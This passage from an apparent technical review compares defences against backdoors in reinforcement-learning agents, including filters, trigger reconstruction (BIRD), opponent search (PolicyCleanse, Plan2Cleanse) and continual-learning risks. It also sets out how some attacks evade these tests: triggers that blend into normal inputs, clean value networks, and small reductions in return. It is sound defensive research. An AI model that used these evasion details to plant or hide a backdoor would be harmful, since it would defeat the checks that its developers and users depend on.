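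For four stacked Atari frames of 84 by 84 pixels, D is 28,224. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the formula gives about 2.8 trillion interactions, ignoring constants. In the *Plan2Cleanse* experiments, the filter worked well with only 12,000 clean steps, so the guarantee does not explain its practical success. *ORAN-DEFEND* reports full recovery with as few as eight clean states. Eight states can span at most eight directions, so the normal inputs in that task must vary in very few ways, which leaves many directions in which the filter can catch a trigger.

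The assumption about the trigger's direction matters more than the amount of data. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) tested the filter on Breakout. With a safe subspace of 20,000 dimensions, it neutralised a simple trigger and preserved normal play. It had no effect on a trigger that resembled ordinary game states, because that trigger lay inside the safe subspace and the filter did not remove it.

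Another filter checks each observation against a prediction. In *Recover Triggered States*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023) run the suspect agent in a clean environment for about 50,000 steps and train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. During deployment, if the observed state is too far from the prediction, the agent acts on the prediction instead.

A small error in the predicted state can lead to a very different action, so they train the network to minimise

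‖true state − predicted state‖ + ‖action on true state − action on predicted state‖

A trigger shown for one step cut the unprotected agent to 57.6% of its normal performance, and one shown for two consecutive steps cut it to 4.7%. With the defence, the agent performed at 101.7% and 95.5% of normal, respectively. Without the part of the loss that compares actions, it performed at 86.6% and 15.0%. The 1.41% drop in reward reported in the abstract matches the average of the two protected results.

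An attack of two steps is short compared with that of Gong and colleagues, who showed their triggers for 20 steps in a row. During a longer attack, the network has to predict each state from its own previous prediction, and the errors build up. Neither filter is likely to stop a trigger that is a real event, such as a robot leaning too far back, because the clean states may include similar events and an accurate prediction would include the event too.

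### Rebuilding the trigger from the value network

False rewards mislead an agent's value network as well as its policy. Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *BIRD* (2023), use this to find the trigger. The defender needs the policy, its value network and a clean environment, and searches for a pattern Δ that makes the agent expect as much reward as possible:

maximise E[ Σₐ π(a | s + Δ) Q(s + Δ, a) ]

Penalties steer the search towards small, compact patterns. The gradient does not pass through the value network, because otherwise the search might find a pattern that distorts that network's estimates without changing what the agent does.

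The defender then adds the pattern to every state, runs the agent and measures the true reward. In a clean agent, a pattern that raises the expected reward should help or make little difference. In a backdoored agent, it should do great harm. The test flags the policy if

(return with the pattern − return without it) / largest possible difference ≤ −0.9

Dividing the change in an agent's score by the largest possible difference accounts for delayed harm that a test on single actions misses. For example, if a Breakout agent's score falls from 298 to 8 and the largest possible difference is 298, the result is about −0.97.

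Chen, Guo and colleagues tested each attack on five backdoored and five clean policies. They measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 when the test flags every backdoored policy and no clean one. They applied the reward test and a test based on patch size to the same reconstructed patterns to see whether the reward test was better.

| Task | F1, fall in reward | F1, patch size |
|---|---|---|
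| Q\*bert | 0.909 | 0.571 |
| StarCraft battles (a team of agents) | 1.000 | 0.347 |
| You Shall Not Pass (two robots competing) | 0.667 | 0.263 |

Measuring reward worked better every time, even though the researchers had carefully tuned the size threshold. But the score of 0.667 on You Shall Not Pass is poor, because a test that flagged all ten policies would get the same score.

To repair the policy, the defender feeds it the reconstructed trigger, finds the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly, and sets their weights to zero. The defender then retrains the whole policy using PPO and true rewards, showing it the reconstructed trigger at intervals. To preserve normal play, the defender limits how much the action probabilities can change in clean states.

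Resetting the neurons was essential because the reconstructed trigger, though seldom identical to the real one, activates many of the same neurons. When the real trigger was present, the repaired Q\*bert agent scored 0 without the reset and 12,694 with it.

The next table compares repairs to agents with *TrojDRL*'s untargeted backdoor. Each cell gives the agent's score without the trigger, then its score with the trigger in every state.

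| Game | No repair | More training on clean data | Bharti and colleagues' filter | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298, 8 | 317, 11 | 142, 140 | 320, 269 |
| Space Invaders | 610, 19 | 614, 21 | 238, 325 | 529, 543 |
| Q\*bert | 13,488, 150 | 13,151, 173 | 4,941, 6,180 | 13,389, 12,694 |
| Seaquest | 1,719, 146 | 1,785, 159 | 932, 853 | 1,741, 1,686 |

Training on clean data had almost no effect on these backdoors. The filter weakened them but reduced the agent's normal score by 46% to 63%. In *Plan2Cleanse*'s tests, the same filter reduced the score by only 6% on Breakout and 3% on Pong. Those tests stopped each Breakout game after 550 steps and each Pong game after one point, which left less time for the filter's errors to accumulate.

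BIRD depends on a value network trained on the false rewards. Chen, Guo and colleagues discuss the possibility that someone could publish a backdoored policy with a clean value network. An attack such as InfrectroRL, which edits the policy's weights after training, need not leave any trace in the value network.

This search may also miss triggers planted by SleeperNets. In theory, SleeperNets keeps the value of a triggered state at or below 1, so if ordinary states are worth 50, a search for high values would avoid the trigger. Yet in *Plan2Cleanse*'s tests, BIRD worked on patch triggers planted with SleeperNets' procedure, raising the triggered Pong score from 0.03 to 0.96. This may be because those backdoors used settings that do not subtract the full future reward.

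SHINE (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also reconstructs a trigger and retrains the policy to suppress its effect. It works in an environment that may itself contain the trigger, so the defender needs no clean data. *Plan2Cleanse* reports that SHINE's published performance could not be reproduced with its official Atari code, even after several emails with SHINE's first author.

### Provoking the agent with an opponent's moves

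When the trigger is a sequence of moves by an opponent, as in *BACKDOORL*, the defender cannot find it by editing an image. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) freezes the suspect agent and trains an opponent against it. The opponent earns reward when the suspect loses reward, so it learns moves that make the suspect fail. For this test, the defender needs to run the agent and see its rewards, but doesn't need its weights.

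The opponent plays for 10 steps in games between humanoid robots and 40 in a race between four-legged "ants", then stands still for 50 steps while the defender watches. The defender waits this long because a triggered agent's rewards may take 40 steps or more to drop clearly below normal. In the humanoid games, the test counts a fall as evidence of a trigger. In the ant race, it checks for an unusually large loss of reward, using the same kind of outlier score as Neural Cleanse.

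A search may succeed from one starting position and fail from another, so the defender repeats it with different random seeds and flags the agent if any search finds a trigger. Guo, Li and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents of each type and classified them all correctly. Individual searches succeeded much less often, in at least 11.6% of seeds for ant agents and 36.6% for humanoid agents.

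They also report that three seeds were enough to catch every backdoor in a separate test, but three are too few for the hardest cases. If the search from each seed independently has an 11.6% chance of finding a trigger, three seeds will find one only 31% of the time, and a defender needs about 25 for a 95% chance.

To repair the agent, the defender replaces the bad actions in recordings of its failures with better ones, then trains the agent to imitate the corrected recordings along with normal play. The repaired agents' winning rates were at least 3% higher than those of agents fine-tuned with the defence suggested in *BACKDOORL*.

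Plan2Cleanse replaces the trained opponent with a tree search. Starting from a given state, the defender tries different opponent moves in a simulator, lets the suspect agent respond and records how much reward it loses. The value of a move is the immediate loss plus the discounted value of the most damaging move that could follow:

Q(s, a) ← −r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The search spends more of its trials on damaging branches. When moves are continuous, it sometimes samples one at random and otherwise picks one close to the most damaging move found so far.

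The table shows the share of searches that found a working trigger within 1,000 episodes.

| Task | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid race | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Ant race | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Mobile network, backdoor almost always responds | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, backdoor sometimes responds | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, backdoor rarely responds | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

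Neither method found a trigger in a clean agent. In the ant race, random moves did about as well as PolicyCleanse, so that task provides little evidence about whether training an opponent helps. The researchers acknowledge that tree search can miss rare triggers and suggest repeating it with several seeds.

Plan2Cleanse leaves the policy's weights unchanged. If a live opponent makes a move close to a known trigger, the defender simulates several possible responses and uses the best one. On the humanoid race, this raised the backdoored agent's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for PolicyCleanse. A clean agent won only 47.0%, so some of the gain must come from planning ahead rather than from removing the backdoor's effect. On the ant race, PolicyCleanse did better, with 40.3% against 31.3%.

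Each correction took 2,000 simulated steps in the robot races and 50 in the mobile network. Those 50 steps took about 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer, which is fast enough for the network. *PolicyGuard* (2026) also aims to defend a running agent step by step, against both patches and opponents' moves.

For Atari, Plan2Cleanse divides the screen into 49 cells, covers one cell at a time and checks whether the agent changes its action. If covering exactly one cell changes the action, that cell gets a vote. In a test of a backdoored model over 1,000 frames, about a tenth of which contained a square trigger, the cell containing the trigger received 14 of 15 votes. In a clean model, the leading cell received 9 of 18. The shares differ clearly, but so few votes are weak evidence of whether a model has a backdoor. Correcting the agent's actions afterwards worked better for smaller triggers.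 On Pong, where 1 is a perfect score, the corrected agent scored 0.99 with a 3-by-3 trigger and 0.75 with a 5-by-5 one.

### Triggers that these tests miss

*TooBadRL* tested Neural Cleanse and Bharti and colleagues' filter against its own attack. Neural Cleanse found no triggers in any of four tasks. The filter lowered the attack's combined score by 2.6% on Acrobot, 5.8% on the two-legged walker, 1.1% on the pendulum and 4.1% on the hopper. Cui and colleagues say that BadRL's triggers can evade state-of-the-art defences.

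The general reason is that both defences look for something abnormal, while TooBadRL puts its trigger in the input that most influences the policy. A filter that removed this input would also damage ordinary play, so it has to let the trigger through, as it does with (2, 0) in the toy example. Neural Cleanse has a related problem. Changing an influential input can also alter a healthy policy's action, in which case the size of the patch is weak evidence of a backdoor. Cui and colleagues attribute BadRL's stealth to triggers tailored to each state, but their published algorithm does not produce such triggers.

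These tests were also unfavourable to the defences. The walker, the pendulum and the hopper have continuous actions, and *TooBadRL* does not explain how it applied Neural Cleanse, which needs a list of classes, to them. It reports no result for a handmade trigger in the same tasks, so it is unclear whether Neural Cleanse could find any trigger there. The pendulum has only three inputs, two for its angle and one for its speed. A filter that keeps all three directions does nothing, and one that drops any of them loses information the agent needs. The combined score also mixes attack success with normal performance, so the small drops do not show how much the filter weakened the backdoor.

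Both sets of results come from researchers who benefit if their own attack succeeds. Defence researchers benefit if attacks fail, and they choose which attacks to test. *TooBadRL* cites BIRD and SHINE but tests neither, and *Plan2Cleanse* uses handmade patches for its Atari tests, so none of these papers tests the newer defences against TooBadRL's tuned triggers.

Defenders can respond best by measuring the damage a trigger does instead of its size, because a trigger that blends in with normal inputs still has to make the agent do something harmful. Chen, Guo and colleagues also tried an attack designed to defeat BIRD's repair, in which the attacker penalised large weights during training so that no neuron would respond unusually strongly. On Space Invaders, BIRD still raised the agent's score with the trigger present from 170 to 512, while its score without the trigger fell only from 582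 to 563. In another attack, they let the trigger change its shape and position from state to state, but this lowered the agent's score only from 580 to 510 even before the defence was applied.

Tests that measure damage can miss backdoors that reduce the return only slightly. BIRD's threshold requires the return to fall by 90% of the largest possible difference. An attacker who wants a trading agent to buy a particular asset at a particular moment may reduce its return by far less than that. A defender could lower the threshold, but would then flag more clean policies with ordinary weaknesses.

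### Agents that keep learning after deployment

A pattern that reliably makes the agent fail reveals a weakness in the tested parameters, whether or not an attacker planted it. A search that finds no such pattern doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a different method or more trials might still find a trigger. The result also applies only to the tested parameters, which will soon change if the agent continues to learn.

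New data can poison the agent after it has passed the test. Further training can also activate a dormant backdoor that was already there, such as Ning and colleagues'. A test for triggered behaviour before that training might find nothing, even with an unlimited search.

Filters can go out of date as well. They learn what normal states look like from clean data collected with the current policy. A Breakout agent that improves after deployment will reach screens that were missing from that data. The filter may distort these new screens, and a prediction network may replace correct observations with wrong predictions.

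Repeating the tests as the agent learns could help, just as testing saved checkpoints could during the original training run. A single early test might miss a backdoor that is still forming, because it would probably respond to its trigger only some of the time, as the hardest-to-find mobile-network backdoors did.

A developer could instead keep the deployed policy frozen and let a separate copy learn from new experience. Before replacing the deployed policy with the copy, the developer would test the copy and collect fresh clean states for any filter. The deployed agent would then always run a tested policy, but it would adapt more slowly, and an attacker could still poison the copy between tests.
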